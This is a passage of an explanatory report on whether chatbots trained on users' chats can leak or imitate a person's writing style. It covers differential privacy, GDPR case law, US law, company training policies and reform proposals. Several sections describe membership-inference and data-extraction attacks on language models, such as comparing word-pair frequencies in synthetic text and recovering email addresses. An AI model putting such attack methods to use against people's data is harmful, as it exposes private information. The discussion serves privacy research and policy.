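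When the passages resembled the rest of the data, the attacker with the model got an AUC of 0.91 on reviews and 0.99 on news, while the attacker with only the synthetic text got 0.74 and 0.68. In a related test, a passage had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model. So synthetic text still leaks, though much less than the model does. Both attackers had the exact passage and four reference models trained on nearly the same data, which is far more than a stranger would have.

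The best attack on the synthetic text compared how often pairs of words occurred together. The model rarely copied whole phrases from a planted passage, and for a typical passage, the median four-word sequence didn't appear in the synthetic text at all. More unusual passages were easier to detect from the model but harder to detect from its output, because a model asked for an ordinary review is unlikely to produce anything strange. By analogy, a user's unusual phrase, such as "toodles, and mind the geese", would probably disappear, while a preference for certain ordinary word pairs, which stylometric software counts, might survive. The comparison is loose, because Meeus and colleagues tested for passages rather than for people.

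A developer can combine the two approaches by training the private model with DP-SGD. By post-processing invariance, the privacy guarantee then extends to everything the model writes and every model trained on that text. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes using synthetic data alongside private training for Gboard. The unit of privacy still matters, because if the private model protects only single conversations, the same limit applies to its text and the models trained on it.

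### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy limits only what the model learns from Ana's chats. Someone who has her emails can still paste them into a prompt, and a model trained with perfect privacy will imitate her writing as well as any other model of the same quality.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide habits that a group shares. Suppose the patients of a small clinic pick up the same odd abbreviation from their nurses. The model can learn the abbreviation even if any one patient's chats are removed, because the other patients' chats still contain it. Anyone who then sees it in one of Ana's emails can guess that she is a patient, even if she has never used the chatbot.

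Text that one person writes and others quote is harder to protect. If Ana pastes in an email from her manager, Dana, a guarantee for each user protects it as part of Ana's data. But if Dana sends a weekly email to ten people and all of them paste it into the chatbot, the email is in ten users' data. With an ε of 2 for each user, the guarantee allows removing all ten to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to e^20.

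Differential privacy needs data that divides into records, ideally one per person. Brown and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that language doesn't divide that way. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's message to Charlie. Counting every conversation Alice took part in as hers also misses that message, because she wasn't in Bob's conversation with Charlie.

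Protecting groups does not solve the problem, they add, because the guarantee weakens exponentially as the group grows, while a secret can stay just as sensitive as more people learn it. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for over a year before publishing. Protecting what they all knew would require a guarantee for each secret, and a developer would have to know where every secret begins and ends.

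*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this by attributing each email to its sender and all its recipients, so one text can belong to several people. It guarantees that replacing the text of every email Alice ever sent or received would barely change the trained model. To provide this guarantee, the developer chooses a subset of the emails in which nobody appears more than k times, then runs DP-SGD on it. Finding the largest such subset is computationally intractable in general, but a simple greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones in most of the paper's tests. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) adapts the selection to run across many computers.

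This covers Bob's reply to Alice but still not his message to Charlie. It protects what people wrote, but not the pattern of who wrote to whom. So Brown and colleagues' objection still applies to secrets.

The objection is much weaker for style. Other people can reveal Ana's divorce in their own words, but they rarely write in her style, so most of the evidence of how she writes is in text she typed. Brown and colleagues accept that the guarantee fits when a person's secrets are only in text that person wrote, such as a search history. A chat log is more like a search history than an email thread. For Ana's writing style, and probably for the reasoning in her messages, a guarantee that covers all her chats is close to the right one.

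Dana's style is the exception, and Ganesh and colleagues' method is hard to apply to it. An email lists its senders and recipients, but a chat log identifies only the account, so the developer would have to read Ana's message to find out that Dana wrote part of it. The method assumes that the developer chooses the subset without looking at the content of the texts. A choice based on content could itself reveal information, so it would need its own share of the privacy budget.

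## When a person's style counts as personal data

A company may have legal duties to the people whose chats it uses, even if it trains with differential privacy. In the European Union, most of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers only personal data. Article 4(1) defines this as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph in the regulation, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

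A person's writing style becomes data only when it is recorded. A chat log records it, and a style profile based on the log or a model trained on the log might too.

### The chat log

A chatbot company normally stores each user's log under their account, so it knows whose log it is. EU law defines personal data as information "relating to" an identified or identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice reads "relating" broadly. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, brought a case over his exam script, and in 2017 the court held that exam answers are personal data. It reasoned that they reflect a candidate's knowledge and sometimes their thought processes and judgment, and that a handwritten script also contains information about their handwriting. The court came close to saying that reasoning and writing style can both be personal data.

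The Court returned to the subject in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments, without the commenters' names, to the auditing firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the Board should have told people about this. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the judges decided three points:

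- A personal opinion is an expression of its author's thinking, so it relates to the author. Nobody needs to examine its content, purpose or effects first.
- Pseudonymised data, which no longer identifies anyone without extra information held separately, is not personal data for everyone in every case. It may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it.
- An organization's duty to inform people depends on whether it could identify them itself when it collected the data, not on whether a later recipient can.

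The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definitions are identical to the GDPR's, according to *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts.

Ana's log, including the spelling, is therefore personal data for the company. If the company removes her account details and sends the log to a contractor, then under the Court's reasoning the file might be personal data for the company but not for the contractor. Chiara (2025) calls this a relative approach in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*. The company would still have had to tell Ana about the contractor when it collected her chats.

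Whether the contractor can identify her depends partly on what other data it has. If it has her emails, it might match them to the prompts. If it has only the prompts, it might still identify her from the things she wrote about, as Lermen and colleagues' system did with anonymous forum accounts. Such systems are getting better and cheaper to run, so a file that was anonymous when the contractor received it may not stay anonymous.

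### A profile of her style, and whether it is biometric

A style profile could be a list of numbers, such as average word length and the share of capital letters, or a written description like the "skills" that COLLEAGUE.SKILL produces. If the company stores the profile with Ana's account, it is information about her and therefore personal data. If the profile has no name attached, whether it is personal data depends on whether someone could match it to her. A profile of how a clinic's patients write on average does not relate to any particular person, unless the clinic is very small.

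The GDPR sets stricter rules for biometric data. Article 4(14) defines it as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification, such as facial images or fingerprints. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

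A style profile fits the definition better than we might expect. Software that counts stopwords and punctuation is technical processing, and a habit of typing "wat" is behaviour. Much of a person's writing style is unconscious, like their gait. The definition names behavioural characteristics separately from physical ones, so it isn't a decisive objection that its examples are features of the body, while people choose their words and can change them.

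Unique identification is the harder condition to meet. The best method in *PromptPrint* failed to recognize most genuine users when it was set to reject strangers reliably, and a profile that weak doesn't identify anyone uniquely. A profile of a prolific blogger might. The same software could therefore produce biometric data about the blogger but not about Ana. No court seems to have ruled on this.

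Whether Article 9 applies also depends on the company's purpose. It might well apply if a company computed style profiles to catch banned users who had opened new accounts, or to find out who wrote anonymous prompts, because the company would be trying to identify people. A company that trains a chatbot isn't trying to identify anyone, even if the model picks up someone's style.

Article 9 applies to most logs for a simpler reason. It also covers information about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, which people often discuss with chatbots. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if it contains one sensitive item and the company can't separate the items when it collects them. One mention of a diagnosis could therefore put Ana's whole log under the stricter rules.

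### Whether the model contains personal data

European authorities disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores none. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Its parameters reflect that "ller" often follows "Mü" in German, which isn't information about Mia.

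The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The Commissioner argues that each of these is meant to identify a particular person or something that belongs to them, and that tokens and parameters are not meant to do this. Unlike an encrypted file, a model has no key that would restore all the training texts.

The Commissioner accepts that attackers sometimes get fine-tuned models to reproduce training data, but doubts that this changes the legal position. A model can produce a true statement about someone by chance, and an attacker can't rule this out without the training data, which companies rarely publish. The Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise and money, and defeating a company's safeguards might be a crime in Germany.

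The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view five months later. The Irish authority had asked it for an opinion because the national authorities had no common position. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board states that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, and that a model can "absorb" personal data into its parameters. It considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or that a query could produce it, even by accident.

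According to the European Data Protection Board, a model designed to provide personal data can never count as anonymous. Its example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to mimic that voice. By the same reasoning, the Llama models in *IMPersona*, which learned to write each person's next message, would be personal data about the people they imitated. Ordinary chatbots aren't designed to provide personal data, so data protection authorities have to assess them case by case.

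The Commissioner agrees with the Board that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, and that the GDPR covers personal data in a chatbot's output. They differ over whether a model contains a person's data if extracting it takes effort. Later evidence favors the Board, at least for facts. Furukawa and Oprea recovered some people's email addresses without seeing the training data. They needed that data to confirm that the addresses were right, but a scammer can check an address by emailing it.

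German institutions don't all agree with Hamburg either. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) reports that in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court held that a model's memorization of song lyrics is a reproduction even if the lyrics exist only as probability parameters. The ruling concerned copyright, so it doesn't settle what "personal data" means, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model stores only general patterns.

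The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It argues that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorized because they appeared often, and that it takes the right prompt to bring them out. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. This account fits style quite well. A model might contain Ana's catchphrase about the geese, and prompting it with one of her emails might bring out the rest of her habits, but a stranger wouldn't have that email.

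Hamburg's argument is stronger for style than for facts. A model probably contains no information about Ana unless it has learned her particular combination of habits and someone could connect that combination to her.

The Board's test, though, puts the burden of proof on the company, which must document the basis for any claim that its model is anonymous. If its evidence doesn't satisfy the authority, the company may have breached the GDPR's accountability rule. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the kind of attack tested. Without a published test for leaks of individual users' style, a company has no standard way to show that its model doesn't leak that style. Under Hamburg's view, the same lack of evidence would count in the company's favor.

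The Board also names differential privacy as a technique authorities should look for, but doesn't distinguish between a guarantee for each user and one for each conversation.

The two authorities also disagree about membership inference. The Board includes it among the attacks a company should test for. The Commissioner sets it aside because it reveals what went into training, not what the model stores. That distinction is correct, but a successful attack would still reveal the diagnosis of the clinic's patients.

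### When a company can train without consent

Because the log is personal data, a company needs a legal basis for training on it, whatever the status of the model. Consent is one. Another is a "legitimate interest", which the Board assesses in three steps:

1. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. The Board accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users can be one.
2. The training must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve the purpose as well.
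3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the company's interest.

Style matters most at the second step. If a company could get an equally good chatbot by masking user turns, or by rewording messages before training on them, it would struggle to show that it needed to train on Ana's exact words. The third step depends partly on whether users could reasonably expect the training. In the Board's view, a line in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that they could.

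A company can improve its case with extra safeguards. The Board suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, offering an unconditional opt-out, and giving people time to object between data collection and training. Of these, only an opt-out before training would protect Ana's style completely.

### Access, objection and erasure

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to access it (Article 15), to have it erased (Article 17) and, where a company relies on legitimate interests to process it, to object (Article 21). The table applies these rights to Ana.

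| Right | Log and style profile | Model, on the EDPB's reasoning | Model, on Hamburg's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of both | Applies unless the model is anonymous, but nobody knows how to show her what it retains of her | Covers only what people type in and what comes out |
| Objection | The company stops using them for training unless it has compelling grounds | Could extend to using a model that retains her data | Doesn't reach the model |
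| Erasure | The company deletes both | Could require changing, retraining or deleting the model | Covers inputs and outputs only |

When Ana objects matters more than the choice between the two views. If she objects before training, the company can leave her chats out. If she objects afterwards, it can leave them out of the next model, but the current one has already been trained on them.

Few companies would retrain a model for one person. Machine unlearning is a cheaper option that adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Scharrenberg and Sun tested whether it removes style. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on questions and answers about translated historical Dutch literature, and used another language model to rate how closely the output resembled the originals in features such as writing style, narrative voice and plot. Fine-tuning increased the resemblance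 beyond what verbatim copying would explain. Unlearning substantially reduced the resemblance but left detectable traces of style.

A literary corpus contains far more of one author's writing than a chat log does, so there is much more for a model trained on it to unlearn. But a developer who wants a model to unlearn a novel knows what to look for, whereas nobody has a list of everything a model learned from Ana. Scharrenberg and Sun also cite work showing that standard tests overestimate how much a model has forgotten. Filters don't solve the problem either, because they can block an email address but not a way of writing.

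If a company trained a model unlawfully, the Board says regulators can also fine it, order it to delete part or all of the dataset and, if proportionate, order it to delete the model. Proportionality depends on the number of people affected, the seriousness of the breach and the cost of the remedy, so one request from Ana would be very unlikely to lead to the deletion of a commercial chatbot's model.

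The two authorities also differ on the duties of companies that use a model developed by someone else. The Commissioner considers that a business deploying a model isn't responsible for unlawful training by its developer, but the Board expects the business to check how the developer obtained the data, unless the model really is anonymous.

Removing users' names before training makes these rights harder to use. Under Article 11, a company need not keep identifying details just to answer requests. If it can't tell which data is Ana's, the rights of access and erasure don't apply unless she supplies information that identifies it. She could point to the phrase "toodles, and mind the geese". A distinctive style would help the company find her chats, as it would help an attacker.

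### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have made the definition of personal data relative to each organization. In wording that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated for comment, information isn't personal data for an organization that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. This makes the second point of *EDPS v SRB* a general rule, which would help contractors who hold logs without names. Another amendment would have let companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI.

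The member states, who negotiate through the Council, first rejected both the AI provision and the new definition of personal data. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they opposed the AI provision, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes a May draft that deleted both. But the AI provision returned in a new form in the position the Council agreed on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this text keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds standards for pseudonymisation and includes "clarifications" about the lawful ground for training AI. It would also allow some use of sensitive data for training, with safeguards.

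The privacy campaign group noyb is much more critical of those clarifications. According to its *AI* (2026), the new Article 88bis would presume that a company's interest in using personal data for AI outweighs the interests of the people concerned, even for chats that are decades old. noyb campaigns against the change, so its reading is probably the least favorable one. If noyb is right, the third step of the Board's test would lose most of its effect, and Ana would have to rely on her right to object, which the text retains.

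None of this is law yet, so the existing GDPR still applies. The European Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business group Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December 2026 that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions in its largest party group.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a case about Ana's chats, whether the company had kept its promises would matter more than whether her style was personal data. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete both the photos and the models it had built with them. If a chatbot company promised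 not to train on chats and did so anyway, the FTC could seek the same remedy without proving that the model retained anyone's style.

California's law is closest to the EU's. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behavior or aptitudes, which would include many style profiles. While the state legislature was considering a bill on personal information in AI models, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote it, expressed dismay at the Hamburg paper, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. The bill became law, and since January 2025 the act has provided that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Californians can ask a business to delete information it collected from them, but unlike in the EU, a business generally doesn't need a legal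 basis to train on its own customers' data.

Biometric laws vary more:

| Law | What it covers | Whether a style profile could count |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, after technical processing that allows or confirms unique identification | Possibly, if the profile is accurate enough |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Physiological, biological or behavioral characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. Its examples include keystroke patterns and gait | Possibly, if the business uses it to identify people |
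| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry | No, because the act expressly excludes writing samples |

The exclusion in Illinois matters because the state's act lets people sue for fixed sums without proving a loss. That has made the act a serious risk for companies that collect face and fingerprint data, but it does not help someone whose writing style a model has copied.

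### Copyright and personality rights

Copyright protects particular works, and a chat message can sometimes be one. According to Managing IP's *Social media posts can be copyright-protected works*, the Court of Justice recently held that a social media post can qualify if it reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. Ana's complaint about washing her hair with a kettle "like its 1890" might pass this test, but "wat color is the sky" almost certainly wouldn't. Even if the complaint passed, copyright would stop people from copying it but not from writing new messages in her style.

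The line between a work and its style isn't always clear. In a pastiche case that the Court decided in April 2026, its Advocate General, who advises the judges, wrote that someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may borrow elements original enough for protection. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) reports that the judges substantially agreed with his approach to the pastiche exception, which covers imitations that the maker intends people to recognize as imitations. A scammer impersonating Ana would want the imitation to go unnoticed, so the exception wouldn't help them. But Ana would have a copyright claim only if the scammer had copied a protected work of hers. Her reasoning style has even less protection, because copyright doesn't cover methods or ideas.

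Personality rights protect people rather than works. In the United States, the singer Bette Midler won a case against Ford in 1988 after its advertising agency hired someone to imitate her singing. The court limited its ruling to distinctive, widely known voices, and Ana is not famous. In Germany, the Constitutional Court upheld damages in 1973 for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a magazine published a made-up interview with her. An ordinary person could use a similar rule against someone who published invented statements under their name, whether or not the statements imitated their style. If Mr. Okafor rehearsed in private against a model that bargained as Ana does, she would probably have no claim of this kind, because he would not publicly attribute anything to her or use her name to sell anything.

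## What consent to training covers, and what it should cover

A company accused of misusing Ana's style can reply that she agreed, because she accepted the terms, left the training setting on and kept typing. If that agreement covers her style, the legal status of style profiles and models matters much less. Whether the agreement covers it depends on what the company offered her and how she understood the offer.

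### What companies do with consumer chats

The table compares the rules for personal accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is based on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as they stood in 2026.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
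|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on ordinary chats | Unless the user opts out | If the user's training setting is on | If the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Chats that an opt-out covers | New ones | New ones, and stored ones in future training runs | Future ones |
| How long it keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to five years for training, if the setting is on | 18 months unless the user changes this, and up to three years if a reviewer has read them |
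| Trains on temporary or incognito chats | No | No | No |

Even after a user opts out of training, Anthropic may train its safety models on conversations that its software has flagged. If the user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. In Gemini, giving feedback sends Google the user's last 24 hours of chats, even if Keep activity is off.

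Meta has offered less choice. According to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), Meta trained on people's chats with its AI and let only users in Brazil and Europe refuse, though it said it wouldn't use deleted chats in future training.

Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or from its API, unless the organization chooses to share it. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe a two-tiered system in which paying organizations get privacy automatically, while consumers have to ask for it, if they can get it at all.

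King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies apparently train on consumer chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. Important details were often missing from the main privacy policy and appeared only in help pages. The researchers needed six documents to find out what OpenAI did with chats.

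Anthropic used to train on chats only if the user opted in, but dropped that rule just before King and colleagues published. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates the new terms to 8 October 2025. Anthropic says users choose to allow training, but Tom's Guide reported in *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* that the setting was on by default. Meta's revised policy of December 2025 covers what other people tell its AI about a user, according to Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025).

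In 2025, Microsoft was the only company whose policies described removing specific kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes separating chats from users' account details and filtering or obscuring sensitive data. As with the WildChat filters, "wat" and the double question marks would presumably remain. King told ABC News in September 2026 that outsiders still don't know what companies remove (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026).

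### What users understand

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 15 of them (7%) had opted out of training, and 61 (29%) had known that they could. The researchers also asked what opting out does:

- 54% chose the correct answer, that the company stops using their data in future but the model keeps the patterns it has already learned.
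- 36% thought that the model would lose those patterns too.
- 10% thought that the company would carry on training on their data.

About 43% of people also wrongly expected that if they deleted their chats, the model would lose what it had learned from them within days.

Some people leave training on because they don't mind it. Three-quarters of the participants already knew that companies might train on chats, and 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about it. But their other answers suggest that many hadn't connected training with its risks. Only 9% were seriously concerned about training, while 42% were seriously concerned about a skilled user forcing a chatbot to reveal other people's chats, which training can make possible. Malki and colleagues suspect that people think of training as improving an app in a general way. About 70% of the sample had a degree, so chatbot users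 as a whole may understand less.

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell what their writing reveals about them. In the study, 240 US adults read short synthetic comments, each of which allowed a language model to infer one fact about its writer, such as age, location or occupation. In one, a person turning 30 mentioned that the people they drove around now respected them more, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight kinds of fact.

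On average, participants spotted the right fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers, and only 8% of them spotted it in all four comments they saw. This measure is crude, because someone who rated everything as likely would have scored 100%. On a second score, which also rewarded ruling out the wrong facts, participants averaged 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers. They had some idea of what a comment gave away, but missed about half of it.

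Next, the researchers told participants which fact the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. In a sample of 124 rewrites, about 60% used paraphrase, which worked 37% of the time. Replacing a specific detail with a more general one worked 67% of the time.

In the experiment on simulated users' "skills", rewording hid most of a person's writing style but much less of their personality. Someone who rewords a message to protect their privacy may therefore still reveal their personality. Neither survey asked about style, and we don't know how many users have considered that a model might learn theirs.

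### Whether Ana's agreement covers her style

The argument that the company may train on Ana's style because she agreed rests on four premises: she knew her style was included, she could refuse, she could withdraw, and she spoke only for herself.

A user who agreed to training on her chats had little chance of knowing what her writing style makes possible, such as software linking her prompts to her emails, or someone trying to make a model write as she does. She did know what her messages contained, including quirks such as "wat", so if she agreed only to the company's use of her text, she knew what she was agreeing to.

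Anthropic lists "custom styles" among the things it may train on. These are saved instructions for how Claude should write, but a user can create one from samples of their own writing. The company may then have a ready-made description of how that person writes.

Nobody has shown that a general chatbot can imitate one of its ordinary users, so a company could fairly say that it can't warn people about that risk. But it could still tell users that it hasn't tested for it.

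Ana could refuse training at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At Google, she would do so by turning off Keep activity, but then her new chats wouldn't appear in her history and Gemini would lose access to her Gmail and other Workspace apps. Most people in Malki and colleagues' survey didn't know that they could opt out, and King and colleagues write that people rarely change default settings. King and colleagues also object to the label on OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", because they think it is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing.

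Google trains on audio recordings of Ana's conversations only if she turns on a separate setting, but it trains on transcripts of the same conversations whenever Keep activity is on, without asking her first. In the EU and UK, its stated legal basis is consent for the recordings and legitimate interests for ordinary chats, so it doesn't rely on Ana's agreement to legally justify training on what she types.

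Opting out of training does not remove what a model has already learned from a user's chats, and Anthropic says so explicitly. Companies treat the user's stored chats differently. Anthropic leaves them out of future training runs, but OpenAI promises only not to train on new conversations. To be safe, the user would have to delete the old ones, and even then OpenAI may keep chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

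Gemini also lets people import their chats from other chatbots. If Ana did this with the Keep activity setting on, Google could train on conversations that she had opted out of sharing with OpenAI. She can withdraw at most her contribution to future models, though more than a third of Malki and colleagues' participants believed they could withdraw much more.

**She spoke only for herself.** This is the weakest premise, because chats are full of other people's writing.

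### People who never agreed

When Ana pastes an email from her manager, Dana, into a chatbot, the company that runs it gets a sample of Dana's writing without asking her. Google tells users to upload only content they have the rights and permissions to share, which makes Ana responsible for getting Dana's consent, but few people would ask a colleague's permission before getting help with a reply.

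Under its rules, Anthropic doesn't train on the raw text of an email that Claude reads through a connection to Ana's email account, but it may if she pastes the email into the chat. If Claude quotes an email from the connected account in a reply, that quote is presumably part of the conversation and so available for training. Meta's policy, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*, covers information that "you or others share with" its AI, so a person can appear in Meta's records without having used the chatbot.

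Shared accounts raise a similar problem. If Ana and her brother use one account, a single setting decides whether both of their chats are used for training, and he may not know it exists. A differential privacy guarantee for the whole account would cover everything either of them typed. It would protect someone with two accounts less well, because the ε values of the two accounts would add up.

Companies differ in whether they train on minors' chats. King and colleagues found that Microsoft didn't train on the chats of signed-in users under 18 and that Google did so only if teenagers opted in. They inferred that Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18, and under its policy since July 2026 it may ask users to confirm their age.

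In the EU, children can consent to online services themselves once they reach an age that each country sets between 13 and 16, so King and colleagues are too simple when they argue that children can't legally consent to training. But a 14-year-old who can legally agree may still be unable to judge what a company could do with years of their writing.

Employees who use a work account usually don't choose whether their chats are used for training. Their employer's contract normally keeps the chats out, but the employer can opt in on everyone's behalf. Anthropic refers these employees to their employer's policy, because the employer is legally responsible for the data. This arrangement protects employees from leaks through the public chatbot but does little to protect them from the employer. A manager with access to the logs could give them to a tool like COLLEAGUE.SKILL and keep the resulting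 imitation of an employee after that person leaves. Even if the employer asked first, a worker might not feel free to refuse.

### Proposals for reform

The table shows whether each of six proposals would address detection of Ana's chats in the training data, repetition of her text, or imitation of her.

| Proposal | Detection | Repetition | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in by default | Prevented for people who don't opt in | Prevented for people who don't opt in | Prevented for people who don't opt in |
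| Separate permission for imitation | No | No | Only deliberate imitation |
| Ban on profiles of named people | No | No | Only imitation that uses a profile |
| User-level privacy guarantee | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Cap on each user's contribution | Reduced | Reduced for habits and repeated phrases | Probably reduced |
| Published leak tests | Measured | Measured | Measured, once a test exists |

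King and colleagues want lawmakers to require companies to get users' opt-in consent before training on their chats. The argument is that most people keep the default setting, and a company should not treat their silence as agreement. Anthropic followed an opt-in rule until autumn 2025, so a leading developer can work that way. King and colleagues also want companies to filter personal information out of chats by default, which would protect personal facts but not a user's writing or reasoning style.

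The main objection is that companies would lose most of their data, and what remained would come from an unusual group of people. King and colleagues quote Microsoft's argument that a wider range of conversations helps its models serve different languages and cultures.

Opt-in could also expose the people who agree to more risk, because each of them makes up a larger share of the data. In the earlier example of distinctive 100-token samples, the user inference signal T was at most 0.02 for someone who wrote one in ten million of the texts. If only one user in twenty opted in, and they wrote about as much as everyone else, that person's share would be one in 500,000 and the limit would rise to about 0.43, so volunteers would need more protection than users do now.

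**Separate permission for imitation.** Under this rule, Ana's consent to training would not allow anyone to build a system that imitates her writing. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 already requires permission to publish an imitation of someone's voice, though it doesn't cover writing style. The best argument for extending this approach to style is that it matches what people are likely to care about. Ana may be happy for her questions about boilers to improve a chatbot's answers and still object strongly to a program that poses as her in messages to her mother.

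The rule would work against a company that sold imitations of real people. But if a general chatbot happened to pick up Ana's style, there would be no imitation project for her to approve, and a scammer wouldn't ask for her approval.

**A ban on profiles of named people.** Anthropic already promises voluntarily not to use personal data from training to build profiles of people. Some of Malki and colleagues' participants wanted something milder, the ability to see or delete any profile a company had made of them. A ban would target the methods that imitate people best, since the most convincing imitations in the research used a model or profile built for one person.

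People often want a chatbot to have a profile of them, such as its memory feature or a custom style made from their own writing. Investigators also profile suspects' writing to find out who sent a threat. A workable ban on profiling would need exceptions for consent and for such investigations, which would make it close to a rule that requires permission.

**A user-level guarantee in place of consent.** Sinha and McKenna favor a guarantee for each user where it is practical, but they don't present it as a replacement for consent. King and colleagues likewise see differential privacy as an addition to their proposals. The argument for replacing consent is that, to give it, Ana has to judge a risk that researchers can't yet measure. A guarantee would limit that risk whether or not she had read the notice.

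But Ana may refuse for reasons unrelated to leaks. She may not want reviewers to read her chats or to help the company build its product. A guarantee addresses neither objection, so it makes more sense to require one for training by default than to treat it as a reason to stop asking for consent.

Capping each user's contribution was the most effective of the simpler defenses that Kandpal and colleagues tried, and it needs no added noise and no decision from the user. If a company trained on at most ten of Ana's conversations, it would use about 20 of her messages, far fewer than the 500 training examples that the small model in *IMPersona* needed.

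One objection to capping the number of conversations used from each person is that the company may discard some of its most useful examples. A cap also conflicts with another privacy measure, because the company has to know which conversations are Ana's to count them, and Anthropic separates chats from account details before using them. It could replace her account with a random code, but that would keep all her chats together and make her easier to recognize if someone stole the data. A user-level guarantee has the same problem.

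**Published leak tests.** The European Data Protection Board already expects companies to document tests of any model they call anonymous, and King and colleagues want companies to publish more about their models and training data. Companies could do both by publishing tests for leaks of individual users' style. A company could train one model with volunteers' chats and another without them, as a researcher could with UserLM, and report the difference. This would be the most informative of the six proposals, because it would show whether ordinary users face a risk large enough to justify the others.

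The objection is that a company would choose the attack and the users to test it on. Averaging the results over all the volunteers could also hide that the model had learned one person's phrases, and a test for imitation would probably still miss reasoning style.
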